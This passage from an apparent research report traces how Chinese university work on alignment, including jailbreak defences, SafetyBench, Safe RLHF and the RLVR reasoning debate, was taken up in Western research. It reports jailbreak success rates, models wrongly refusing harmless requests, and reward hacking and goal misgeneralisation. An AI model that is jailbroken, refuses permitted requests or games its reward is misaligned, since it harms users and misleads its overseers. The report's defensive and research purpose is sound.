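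Critics in 2026 still raise the same objection. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step scorer brings back the "gameability and opacity" that checkable answers had removed. It proposes using programs to check intermediate steps too, which is possible when each step has a formally specified output type but not for free-form reasoning. It cites Math-Shepherd only as an example of automatic labelling.

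### Oversight or higher scores

OpenAI's safety argument depended on people endorsing each step. Math-Shepherd, OmegaPRM and PRIME replace human judgement with the final answer, so a good step is one that tends to lead to the right result. Setlur and colleagues go further and reject correctness as the standard, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach a solution. That is reasonable if the aim is to solve more problems, but a developer who wants to know whether the written reasoning is sound would want incorrect steps marked down.

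These methods also need problems with known answers, which Luo and colleagues list as a limitation. Oversight matters most when nobody can easily check the result, as with a long research plan, but in those cases there is no known answer to compare the continuations with. All four teams judged success mainly by how many problems the models solved. Their work is good evidence that step scores can raise test results, but weak evidence that the scores help people supervise reasoning.

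Automatic step labelling has spread beyond mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels steps by sampling continuations, as Math-Shepherd does, to train a model that writes software tests. When the researchers checked 450 labels by hand, they corrected 46, or about 10 percent.

Labels for reasoning itself appear to be less reliable. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that search for documents before answering, uses a language model to judge each step. The researchers checked a sample of 50 runs and agreed with 84 percent of its labels. They also compared its labels with a frontier model's, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. They attribute the low score for reasoning steps to how subjective it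 is to judge whether a thought adds anything useful.

Math-Shepherd is now part of the standard history of process reward models in mathematics. *MM-PRM* (2025), on problems with images, rates tree searches such as OmegaPRM as more effective. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces the development of such labels from OpenAI's human labels through Math-Shepherd to OmegaPRM. It then uses labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language. This is closer to oversight than counting successful continuations, because Lean checks whether a step is valid without needing a final answer for comparison.

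*StepSafe* (2026) applies step labels directly to safety by training a model to decide when to intervene as an AI agent works through a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 proposes a label for each step from the evidence available at that point, and a second model accepts, revises or rejects it. The checks look for errors such as assuming that an agent may use a tool just because it is available. Neither model may refer to later events, so a step cannot count as safe only because the outcome was good. This is closer to OpenAI's original idea of judging the step itself than to Math-Shepherd's method of judging it by what follows.

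## Jailbreak defences and red-teaming research

In 2023, researchers in China and Hong Kong published three early defences against jailbreaks. All three can work by adding text to the conversation, without retraining the model. Western uptake of this kind of work is easy to check because benchmarks list the defences and tests they use, and the main Western benchmarks include very little of it.

### Self-reminders

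A self-reminder puts a short note before and after the user's message, telling the chatbot to answer responsibly and write nothing harmful. Xie, Yi and colleagues tested this in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (2023), using 58 jailbreak prompts, each combined with ten harmful requests. The share of successful jailbreaks fell from 67.21 to 19.34 percent on ChatGPT and from 20.00 to 4.65 percent on GPT-4. Using only one note worked less well.

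The method was much less effective on Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, where the jailbreak success rate fell only from 86.69 to 69.62 percent. The team argues that a reminder helps only if earlier training has taught the model to refuse.

The first authors worked at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei. The last two authors worked at American-owned Microsoft Research Asia. Tsinghua's only link to the work is one co-author, and the other three universities have no link. Western use of self-reminders would therefore be weak evidence of influence by the four university groups.

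### Goal prioritization

The second defence clearly comes from Tsinghua. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, who proposed it in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (2023), all work in Minlie Huang's CoAI group except for one co-author at Huawei. They argue that jailbreaks succeed because training teaches a model to be both helpful and safe without establishing which takes priority.

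Their prompt instructs the model to put safety first and gives two examples, a harmless question with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal. Before it answers, the model writes a sentence or two about whether the request is safe. Developers can hide this assessment from users.

The team combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions. It also measured how often the models wrongly refused harmless requests, using 250 questions from XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process. The table gives percentages, and the last row averages all seven models tested.

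| Model | Jailbreaks that succeed: no defence | Self-reminder | Goal prioritization | Harmless questions refused: no defence | Self-reminder | Goal prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.4 | 28.1 | 3.6 | 17.2 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 17.2 | 20.4 | 24.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 64.5 | 51.6 | 20.8 | 8.4 | 46.8 | 38.4 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 21.0 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 36.4 | 72.8 | 52.8 |
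| Average | 49.8 | 28.9 | 12.5 | 23.9 | 51.4 | 36.3 |

On average, goal prioritization stopped more jailbreaks than self-reminders and caused fewer wrongful refusals. Models using it still refused about one more harmless question in every eight than they did without it. It is less clear which defence is better on GPT-4, where goal prioritization caused more wrongful refusals and stopped only 4.1 percentage points more jailbreaks. The classifier that judged the answers was about 96 percent accurate, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

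The defence seems to depend on both its examples and its written reasoning. Removing the examples raised the jailbreak success rate on ChatGPT from 3.6 to 10.8 percent, and removing the reasoning raised it to 10.5 percent. When the team wrote jailbreaks specifically to counter the defence, the rate rose from 3.6 to 7.8 percent.

The defence also lowered the quality of ordinary answers, especially from small models. On one set of everyday questions, Vicuna-7B beat an older OpenAI model 72.5 percent of the time without the defence and 50.0 percent with it. GPT-4's win rate fell from 96.3 to 92.5 percent.

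A second version builds the priority into training. Each harmful question appears twice in the training data, once with an instruction to put safety first, followed by a refusal, and once with an instruction to put helpfulness first, followed by a harmful answer. The data also includes 10,000 harmless prompts from UltraFeedback. Jailbreaks succeeded against the resulting Llama 2 13B model 6.6 percent of the time, compared with 20.3 percent after ordinary training on refusals. Leaving out the harmful answers raised the rate only to 8.0 percent. Including them therefore helped only slightly, and it is risky because anyone who could change the instruction could presumably switch off the model's safety.

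### In-context defence

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) start each conversation with one or two examples of a harmful request being refused. One author was at MIT and the rest were at Peking University. Yaodong Yang, who leads the team behind Safe RLHF, was not a co-author.

They explain the effect by treating the model as a mixture of a safe part and a harmful part, where the harmful part has a share $\lambda$. They assume that a refusal is at least $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely to come from the safe part as from the harmful one. Each refusal already in the conversation therefore makes the safe part a better explanation of the text so far. After $k$ refusals, the odds that the next answer comes from the harmful part are at most

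$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,e^{-k\Delta}$$

If the harmful part's share is 20 percent and the safe part is 20 times as likely as the harmful part to produce a refusal, one example of a refusal cuts the harmful share to about 1.2 percent, and two cut it to 0.06 percent. This would explain why so few examples are enough, but the calculation assumes that the examples change only the balance between the two parts.

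The experiments gave less regular results. Two examples cut one automated attack's success rate on Vicuna from 60 to 4 percent, but another's only from 59 to 48 percent. On GPT-4, they cut the second attack's success rate from 20 to 2 percent. When the researchers tailored the first attack to the defended model, its success rate averaged 40 percent across three open models, compared with 65 percent with no defence.

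Wei and colleagues say that in-context defence avoids the problem of refusing harmless requests, citing nearly unchanged scores on standard language tasks and MT-Bench. Xie and colleagues used similar tasks to check the side effects of self-reminders. Such tasks contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so they would not reveal the problem that Zhang and colleagues found with XSTest. How much in-context defence increases wrongful refusals is therefore still unknown.

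### SafetyBench

The CoAI group also led work on a safety test, *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023), with co-authors at Peking University, Northwest Minzu University and the state-owned company China Mobile. *SafetyBench* has 11,435 multiple-choice questions, each in Chinese and English, on seven subjects: offensiveness, bias, physical health, mental health, illegal activities, ethics, and privacy and property. The team left out politically sensitive topics because the right answers might differ between Chinese and English contexts.

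About 2,000 questions came from exams and about 3,500 from ChatGPT, with human checks. Most of the rest were adapted from older datasets. The researchers used Baidu's translation service because ChatGPT sometimes refused to translate a question or turned an unsafe option into a safe one.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score exactly, since no judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Of the 25 models the team tested, GPT-4 did best, scoring 88.9 percent in English and 89.2 percent in Chinese, while random guessing would give 36.7 percent. GPT-4's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because in the final quality check the researchers rechecked only the questions it had got wrong. They deleted or corrected the faulty ones, but mistakes in the answer key that matched GPT-4's answers stayed in.

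A model can recognise the safe option and still write something harmful. On SafetyBench, ChatGPT scored 78.8 percent in English and Llama 2 13B Chat scored 62.7 percent, but in the goal-prioritization experiments, jailbreaks succeeded about three times as often against ChatGPT as against Llama. The SafetyBench team found that its scores correlate with how safely models write, but this evidently does not extend to jailbreaks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes SafetyBench as a complement to jailbreak tests.

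SafetyBench's public leaderboard accepts submissions, but the team produced the scores in the paper itself. There is no clear example of a developer or institute outside China publishing its own SafetyBench results. Poor upkeep may discourage outsiders from using Chinese safety benchmarks in general. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University recalls checking three and finding that only one, run by a government research academy, was updated regularly.

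### Counting Chinese work in Western benchmarks

To compare benchmarks, we count a defence, attack or test as Chinese if a first author of its paper worked at a university in mainland China or Hong Kong. Self-reminders, goal prioritization, in-context defence and SafetyBench would all count.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a standard test of attacks and defences from the University of Pennsylvania, two Swiss universities and Sony AI. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) combines five tests into one safety score. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues) reviews 144 open safety datasets and records which ones developers used when they released 29 leading models.

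| Source | What it includes | Chinese by the first-author rule |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 5 defences | 0 |
| JailbreakBench | 4 attacks | 0 |
| HELM Safety | 5 tests | 0 |
| SafetyPrompts | The 5 datasets most used in model releases | 0 |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the samples are small and the last two rows share two tests. Only three of the five defences in JailbreakBench come from papers. If one in five published defences came from China, a random choice of three would include no Chinese ones about half the time.

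Members of the JailbreakBench team had created one of the three defences and two of the four attacks they chose. Researchers naturally start with methods they know and have working code for, which puts distant groups at a disadvantage whatever the quality of their work.

The full SafetyPrompts review is a larger sample, but it counts a dataset for an institution if any co-author works there. By that more generous rule, Tsinghua and the Chinese University of Hong Kong each have 4 of the 144 datasets, while Stanford and Ai2 each have 15. The published ranking omits Chinese universities with fewer than four, so the total for China could be higher.

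Röttger and colleagues may also have missed some Chinese work. They asked for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, both blocked in mainland China, and then followed references from the datasets they had found. Bocconi University in Italy, where three of the four reviewers work, has 11 datasets in the review. The review is good evidence that Chinese universities are far from central to the safety datasets Western researchers know, but weaker evidence of how many datasets those universities have produced.

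### Why use as a baseline is shallow uptake

A prompt defence is most likely to appear in other researchers' papers as a baseline. This use is easy to document because they have to name the method, cite it and report its score. It also takes little work, since a researcher can add a self-reminder in minutes, whereas reusing a preference dataset means building a training run around it.

Researchers usually include a baseline to show that their own method beats it, so they have little reason to get the best out of it. The Tsinghua and Peking papers both compare their defences with self-reminders, which perform worse on average in both. Wei and colleagues put the reminder only in the system message, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation, although Xie and colleagues had found that reminders on both sides of the user's message worked better. The baseline Wei and colleagues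 used was therefore probably weaker than the original defence.

A Western paper that made the same comparison would fall under the second of the four levels of uptake, use as a test or baseline. It would show that the researchers knew of the defence and thought it worth beating, but not that anyone relied on it to protect users.

### Against the defences of 2025 and 2026

By 2024 some Western defences were already stronger than in-context defence on weak models. Chao and colleagues found that a filter using Meta's Llama Guard to check the user's prompt cut the success rate of one automated attack on Vicuna from 69 percent to zero. In-context defence reduced the same attack's success rate only from 59 to 48 percent. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different sizes of Vicuna and different requests. Chao and colleagues also reused attack prompts written for the undefended model,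 which is an easier test for a defence. On GPT-4 the attack succeeded only 1 or 2 percent of the time against either defence.

Better training now blocks many of the jailbreaks that these prompts were used to block in 2023. Zhang and colleagues saw this early, when their jailbreaks succeeded 48.3 percent of the time against the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but only 11.9 percent against the January 2024 version, with no added defence. Goal prioritization lowered the second figure to 0.5 percent, so the prompt still helped, but there were far fewer successful jailbreaks left to block.

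This progress has been uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) collected HELM scores in November 2025. In these scores, GPT-5 got 0.98 out of 1 on HarmBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.65 and Grok 4 0.40. In July 2026, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 a perfect 1.00 for safety across four languages, DeepSeek V3.2 0.52 and Mistral Large 0.17. A safety prompt can barely raise the best of these scores, but it might still help the weaker models.

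Jailbreaks may still work on models that score highly on these tests. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, which marks the test as saturated, HELM sends each harmful request directly, without the attack methods in the original benchmark. The tests also compare models rather than defences, so they cannot be used to rank the three prompts exactly. The prompts most likely rank below current safety training and guard models, and serve as an easily added extra layer for developers who cannot retrain the model they use.

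## What the Chinese methods took from Western work

Chinese groups built their best-known alignment methods largely from parts that Western labs had already published. Their papers credit most of these parts, so a reader can trace them to their sources.

### The ingredients of four methods

The table shows which parts of four papers from 2023 and early 2024 came from Western work and which came from Chinese work. An entry is marked Western or Chinese if all of it came from that side, and shared if both contributed. "Labels" are the judgements used in training, and the "judge" is whoever or whatever graded the results. The Fudan row covers only the method of finding bad labels by vote and has no entry for the base model.

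| Paper | Core idea | Theory | Base model | Prompts | Labels | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, Safe RLHF (Peking) | Shared: Anthropic's helpful-harmless framing, Peking's limit on harm | Western: constrained reinforcement learning | Western: Meta's LLaMA, tuned on Stanford's Alpaca data | Shared: Anthropic, Tsinghua, Peking | Chinese: local annotators | Shared: GPT-4 and annotators |
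| Cui and colleagues, UltraFeedback (Tsinghua) | Western: feedback from AI, credited to Anthropic and Google | Western: Llama 2's reward-model recipe | Western: LLaMA and Llama 2 | Shared: six public collections | Western: GPT-4 | Shared: GPT-4 and human judges |
| *Math-Shepherd* (Peking and DeepSeek) | Shared: step scores from DeepMind and OpenAI, automatic labels from China | Western: Monte Carlo tree search | Shared: Llama 2, LLemma, Mistral, DeepSeek | Western: GSM8K and MATH | Western: continuations by LLemma, checked against known answers | Western: published answer keys |
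| Wang and colleagues, second RLHF report (Fudan) | Chinese: ten reward models vote on doubtful labels | Western: Bradley-Terry, PPO, Llama 2's margin | – | Western: Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Shared: Anthropic's labels, corrected at Fudan | Western: GPT-4 |

Thirteen of the 23 entries are Western, eight are shared and two are Chinese. All four theories are Western, but Chinese researchers contributed to three of the four core ideas. The Chinese groups mostly took existing tools and combined them in new ways.

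Some of the marks are debatable. Cui and colleagues took AI feedback from earlier work, but they argued that earlier versions covered too few subjects or formats, and they made scale and variety their main aim. Anyone who considers that a separate idea would mark UltraFeedback's core idea as shared. Voting among models is also an old technique, so the only Chinese contribution in the Fudan entry is applying it to preference labels.

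The base-model column partly reflects which models were available in 2023. Of the 17 models that generated answers for UltraFeedback, ten belonged to the LLaMA family and none started from a Chinese base model. Math-Shepherd, which came out two months later, included a DeepSeek base model.

### Safe RLHF part by part

Safe RLHF is the easiest of the four to trace because its paper cites a source for almost every part. Anthropic researchers described the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022. The theory of maximising reward while keeping expected costs under a limit comes from work on constrained Markov decision processes. For this, Dai and colleagues cite a textbook by Eitan Altman, who worked at the French institute Inria. They credit their initial objective, which limits the cost of every answer, to a 2017 paper by Yinlam Chow (then at Stanford) and colleagues.

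The training procedure follows OpenAI's InstructGPT, and the method for turning pairwise comparisons into Elo ratings follows Anthropic. The rival methods in the experiments also have Western sources. The plain safety classifier came from DeepMind, and the fixed weighting of reward and cost draws on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. To justify using GPT-4 in place of human judges, the team cites researchers at National Taiwan University rather than a Western source.

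The first round's prompts came mainly from Anthropic's red-team collection and from a safety test that Minlie Huang's group at Tsinghua made for Chinese chat models. Peking researchers wrote their own attacks for the later rounds.

The labels are the only wholly Chinese part, though the text was in English and every annotator had to be highly proficient in the language. The team considered international platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk but chose a local company so that it could meet the annotators in person. The annotators earned between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour, about two to two and a half times the local average.

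The method introduced separate human rankings for helpfulness and harm, a cost model that learned where harm begins as well as which answer is more harmful, and a weight on harm that changed during training. Dai and colleagues describe it as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, the University of Massachusetts paper that introduced HC-RLHF, broadly supports that claim. It credits the Peking group with formalising the constrained approach and influencing later work. But it also counts Llama 2 and BeaverTails as earlier uses of a safety constraint, so the claim to be first is stronger for the full mathematical treatment than for the general idea.

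### The parts in circulation

HC-RLHF shows how much alignment research had mixed Chinese and Western models and data by 2025. The Massachusetts team used Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, Stanford's Alpaca instructions, and Peking's BeaverTails preference data, whose prompts had come mostly from Anthropic. GPT-4 judged the results, partly on test prompts from Peking's Safe RLHF code repository. The team itself contributed the statistical safety test, which is based on the 2019 Seldonian framework.

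Under the table's rules, HC-RLHF's theory and judge are Western, its labels are Chinese, and its core idea, base models and prompts are shared. That gives it two Western entries, one Chinese and three shared, the same totals as Safe RLHF. Few people would call HC-RLHF, an American paper, derivative because of those totals. The match is less surprising, though, given that HC-RLHF was designed to extend Safe RLHF.

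After finding doubtful labels in Anthropic's preference dataset, Wang and colleagues re-released it with a measure of preference strength and a validation set relabelled by GPT-4. This version combines Anthropic's conversations, Fudan's analysis and judgements from OpenAI's model. In the same report, they used SimCSE, a technique developed jointly by researchers at Princeton in the US and Tsinghua in China, to help reward models distinguish similar answers.

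### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer. Many researchers believed that RLVR taught models new ways to reason. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it only made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Researchers in several countries then worked on this question. Seven of the paper's eight authors worked at Tsinghua's LeapLab, which is separate from the university's two alignment groups, and one worked at Shanghai Jiao Tong.

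The team could not settle this with an average score, so it used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

In an invented example, a base model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After training, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts but never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both (the chance for B is 99.4 percent), while the trained model would solve only A.

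Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and problems with images. As one model trained, its single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while its pass@256 fell. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation from a stronger model's written reasoning did increase the number of problems a model could solve.

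A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. At least one solution was sound for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that the base model rarely solved, and for five of six problems from a much harder mathematics contest. Code showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. The team also claims that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model, but the evidence for this is weaker because the team analyzed the probabilities of those paths on only two problems.

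The study also combined Western and Chinese work. Its models came from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and its algorithms included OpenAI's PPO and DeepSeek's GRPO. It measured pass@k, which OpenAI researchers had used for code in 2021. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that narrower tests by DeepSeek and a group at Carnegie Mellon had already shown pass@k declining after training. Their contribution was to turn these observations into a general claim that others could test.

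The study was one of three runners-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Ten of the 14 committee members worked in North America or Europe. NeurIPS (2025) called the finding critically important and hoped it would encourage new kinds of reinforcement learning. An award is good evidence of attention, but it does not count as any of the four levels of uptake because the committee did not use the work.

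Other researchers used the Tsinghua result, often as a claim to test. In 2025 NVIDIA researchers reported that prolonged training does let models solve new problems. This is the clearest example of a Western company engaging with the question. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) presents the Tsinghua result as the critical view of RLVR and studies the issue mathematically. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate fundamental and unresolved.

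*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a reply from outside the West, by researchers in Guangzhou and Singapore and at Zhejiang University. They point out that algorithms such as GRPO learn by comparing several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. The researchers gave models a few worked solutions from a stronger model, covering 20 problems per round for three rounds, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR left it 0.5 points below. This result supports the Tsinghua finding as much as it answers it, because training on the worked solutions is a small amount of distillation.

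*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) poses a stronger challenge. It tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that ordinary RLVR made some of them solvable. The total number of solvable problems still fell because the model became unable to solve a larger number of others. A lower pass@256 therefore does not prove that a model has learned nothing new.

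The gains still look small in most tests. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. The paper also found that longer training added a modest amount of real reasoning ability.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models, all of which already wrote out long reasoning. Under tight length limits, most of the change in score came from whether a model finished its answer within the limit. Solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only about five of those solutions held up. Four of the five smallest starting models came from DeepSeek or Alibaba, so Chinese companies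 now supply many of the base models in this field.

### Following or sharing

Chinese groups may mostly extend Western agendas, and the dates of three papers in the table support this reading. Anthropic's paper on helpfulness and harmlessness came out 18 months before Safe RLHF, its paper on AI feedback ten months before UltraFeedback, and OpenAI's paper on step-by-step supervision seven months before Math-Shepherd. In each case, the Chinese team found a cheaper or more precise way to work on a problem a Western company had chosen.

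Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* makes a similar argument about companies. Based on visits to several of them in 2026, it concludes that the cliché "America innovates, China imitates" is still useful. One researcher who trained agents took some cues on safety from METR, an American evaluation group. Another used Western evaluators to judge new models and said that people did not consider Chinese benchmarks reliable. The article also credits Chinese companies with real advances in robotics, image generation and efficiency. It is weak evidence about universities, because the visiting group met only a few people at each company, all of whom wanted to make a good impression.

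The other reading is that researchers in China and the West now draw on one shared literature. Hugging Face built Zephyr from a French base model, two Tsinghua datasets, a Stanford training method and GPT-4's judgements, and nobody takes this as proof that Hugging Face only follows others. Google DeepMind researchers improved a labelling method that came partly from Peking University. Researchers in Beijing, Guangzhou and American companies have argued over RLVR using each other's results, with little regard for where those results came from.

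The table shows that the Chinese methods were neither developed independently of Western work nor copied from it, which rules out the extreme versions of both views. It does not show which of the two milder readings is right, because it only records where the parts came from, while the dispute is about who chooses the problems. It also has no comparison group, and most American papers of 2023 would have many Western entries too, since the leading models, datasets and judges were American.

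The order in which questions appeared is better evidence, and it supports the first reading for 2023 and the second for recent work on reasoning. However, the Tsinghua study is about models' capabilities, not their safety. In safety research, Safe RLHF is still the best example of a Chinese university setting a problem for a Western team, because its lack of a formal guarantee prompted HC-RLHF.

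## What the reference lists of frontier companies show

The reference lists in frontier companies' research papers are the best public record of the outside work these companies draw on. A reference alone shows only that a work was cited, but the text around it may show that the work was used more deeply.

### Five papers from four companies

The sample is five alignment papers from August 2025 to January 2026. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers train models to be as helpful as they safely can, instead of either answering in full or refusing. Google DeepMind's *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) is about training a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains irrelevant cues, such as jailbreak text. In Meta's *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), one model gives feedback on the safety of another's answers. Anthropic's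 *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes classifiers that guard Claude against jailbreaks. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examines what happens inside a model when it drifts out of its usual assistant role. It comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

In this section, a cited work belongs to one of the four Chinese universities if its first author worked or studied there. "Confirmed" means the cited paper lists that university as the first author's affiliation. "Probable" means the authors' names suggest one of the four universities, but the paper's affiliations were not checked.

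| Paper | Company | References | Confirmed | Probable | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* | OpenAI | 21 | 2 | 0 | Background |
| *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* | Google DeepMind | 33 | 0 | 0 | – |
| *The Alignment Waltz* | Meta | 54 | 0 | 1 | Background |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Anthropic | 32 | 0 | 0 | – |
| *The Assistant Axis* | Anthropic fellows | 37 | 0 | 2 | Background |
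| Total | | 177 | 2 | 3 | |

The confirmed references make up 1.1 percent of the total, or 2.8 percent with the probable ones. All five appear in discussions of related work, and none is used as a baseline, data source or method.

The total depends on how student interns are counted. One of OpenAI's two references is to *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Chenyu Shi was at Fudan but did the work as an intern at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where the last two authors worked. Concordia AI looks at the last two or three authors, so it would credit the paper mainly to the laboratory. That would leave Safe RLHF as the only confirmed reference.

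Meta's list also includes DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced the GRPO training algorithm. Its first author was a Tsinghua student interning at DeepSeek. The paper is not in the table because DeepSeek ran the project, but counting it would give six references instead of five.

### How the companies use the work

OpenAI's citation of Safe RLHF matters most because it appears in the paper on safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* mentions Safe RLHF as an earlier way to balance helpfulness and harmlessness by keeping harm under a set limit. OpenAI's method instead combines both in one reward, which penalises unsafe answers by severity and gives credit for indirect help, such as explaining a risk or suggesting a legal alternative. Safe RLHF also penalises worse harm more heavily, but OpenAI does not credit it as the source of that idea,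 so the similarity is weak evidence of adoption.

The overall share is low partly because of the papers' subjects. OpenAI cites five earlier works on the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and two of them are the Peking and Fudan papers. The four universities have published much less on activation probes or a model's sense of its own role, which are the subjects of the Anthropic papers. Companies also cite themselves and each other heavily. Of the 21 works in OpenAI's list, seven are its own and four are Anthropic's.

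OpenAI cites the Fudan paper to support its point that too much emphasis on harmlessness makes models refuse harmless requests. Shi and colleagues wrote 300 harmless questions containing alarming words, and seven models refused an average of 31.6 percent of them. To reduce these refusals, they ran each model with and without a prompt that stresses safety, measured how much the prompt raised the probability of words such as "sorry", and then lowered the probability of those words. This cut refusals by an average of 20 percent with almost no effect on safety. OpenAI does not use this method.

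*The Alignment Waltz* cites a paper in which Rui Zheng and colleagues, several of them from Fudan, train an attacking model and a defending model against each other. Meta's researchers contrast their own method with this one, because their two models cooperate and both stay in use after training. *The Assistant Axis* cites two papers that are probably from Fudan and gives each a single sentence in a list of research on role-playing.

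The training code for Meta's *The Alignment Waltz* builds on two open frameworks, OpenRLHF and MARTI. MARTI, which comes from a Tsinghua group's GitHub account, is general software for training several models together, not an alignment method. Meta's experiments ran on it, which is a more substantial use of Tsinghua's work than any of the five citations, but a count of references misses it because the paper credits MARTI only in a footnote.

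Two of the companies also relied on free outside data, but none of it came from the four universities. For training, Meta took 10,000 attack prompts from WildJailbreak and 10,000 harmless but risky-sounding prompts from OR-Bench, and used Ai2's WildGuard to label the answers. Google DeepMind's tests in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* included HarmBench, XSTest and WildGuard's test set. Western-led teams made all of these. Even if frontier companies have little need for free data when they train their products, that cannot explain why their research papers use Ai2's data and not Peking's. Possible reasons are habit and Peking's non-commercial licences.

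### Open-model papers and the limits of the count

Open-model groups differ from frontier companies in how they use the work they cite. Hugging Face's papers on Zephyr and SmolLM2 cite UltraFeedback as training data, and Ai2 cites it for a procedure followed in building Tülu 3. Each of these citations would add one to a count, the same as OpenAI's brief mention of Safe RLHF. The difference in use is clear, but without a matching count of their reference lists, we don't know whether open-model papers also cite the four universities more often.

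Five papers are far too few to estimate a rate for the field, and all the confirmed references come from the OpenAI paper. The sample includes no Microsoft papers and nothing later than January 2026, so it misses most of a year in which the companies released several new models. Country-level citation data covers many more papers but cannot show how a particular lab used a particular work.

The sample also has no system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models. System cards would probably add little, because they mainly report test results and cite few research papers. They also rarely list individual training datasets, so they would not settle whether a company trained on a Chinese one.

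### The Peking-led survey

Two works from Yaodong Yang's team at Peking University seem especially likely to be cited for their ideas. The first, *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), surveys the whole field. Most of its authors were at Peking, with others at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Southern California and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

The survey gives alignment four goals, abbreviated as RICE:

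- **Robustness:** the system behaves well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions.
- **Interpretability:** people can understand how it reaches its decisions.
- **Controllability:** people can direct it and stop it.
- **Ethicality:** it respects human values and moral norms.

It then divides the research into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment means training a system to be aligned, through human feedback and methods that keep its behaviour stable in new situations. Backward alignment means checking the trained system and governing its use, through safety tests, interpretability research and regulation. The two form a cycle because problems found in testing guide the next round of training, as in Safe RLHF's three rounds.

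The survey also sorts most alignment failures into two kinds. In reward hacking, a system exploits a gap between the reward and what its designers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns the wrong goal even though the reward was right. The survey's example is an agent in the video game CoinRun that often runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin when testers move it.

Ji and colleagues admit that it can be hard to tell whether a model misapplied what it learned or was rewarded for the wrong behaviour. For example, a chat model may give detailed harmful advice for the first reason, or because its labellers rewarded detailed answers even when they were harmful.

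Western researchers had already described both failures, and the survey credits them. Its own contribution is how it organizes existing work, so a citation to it usually supports a general statement about the field. None of the five company papers cites it, but other researchers still do. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (November 2026) lists what appears to be the same survey under a later title, along with PKU-SafeRLHF.

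### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

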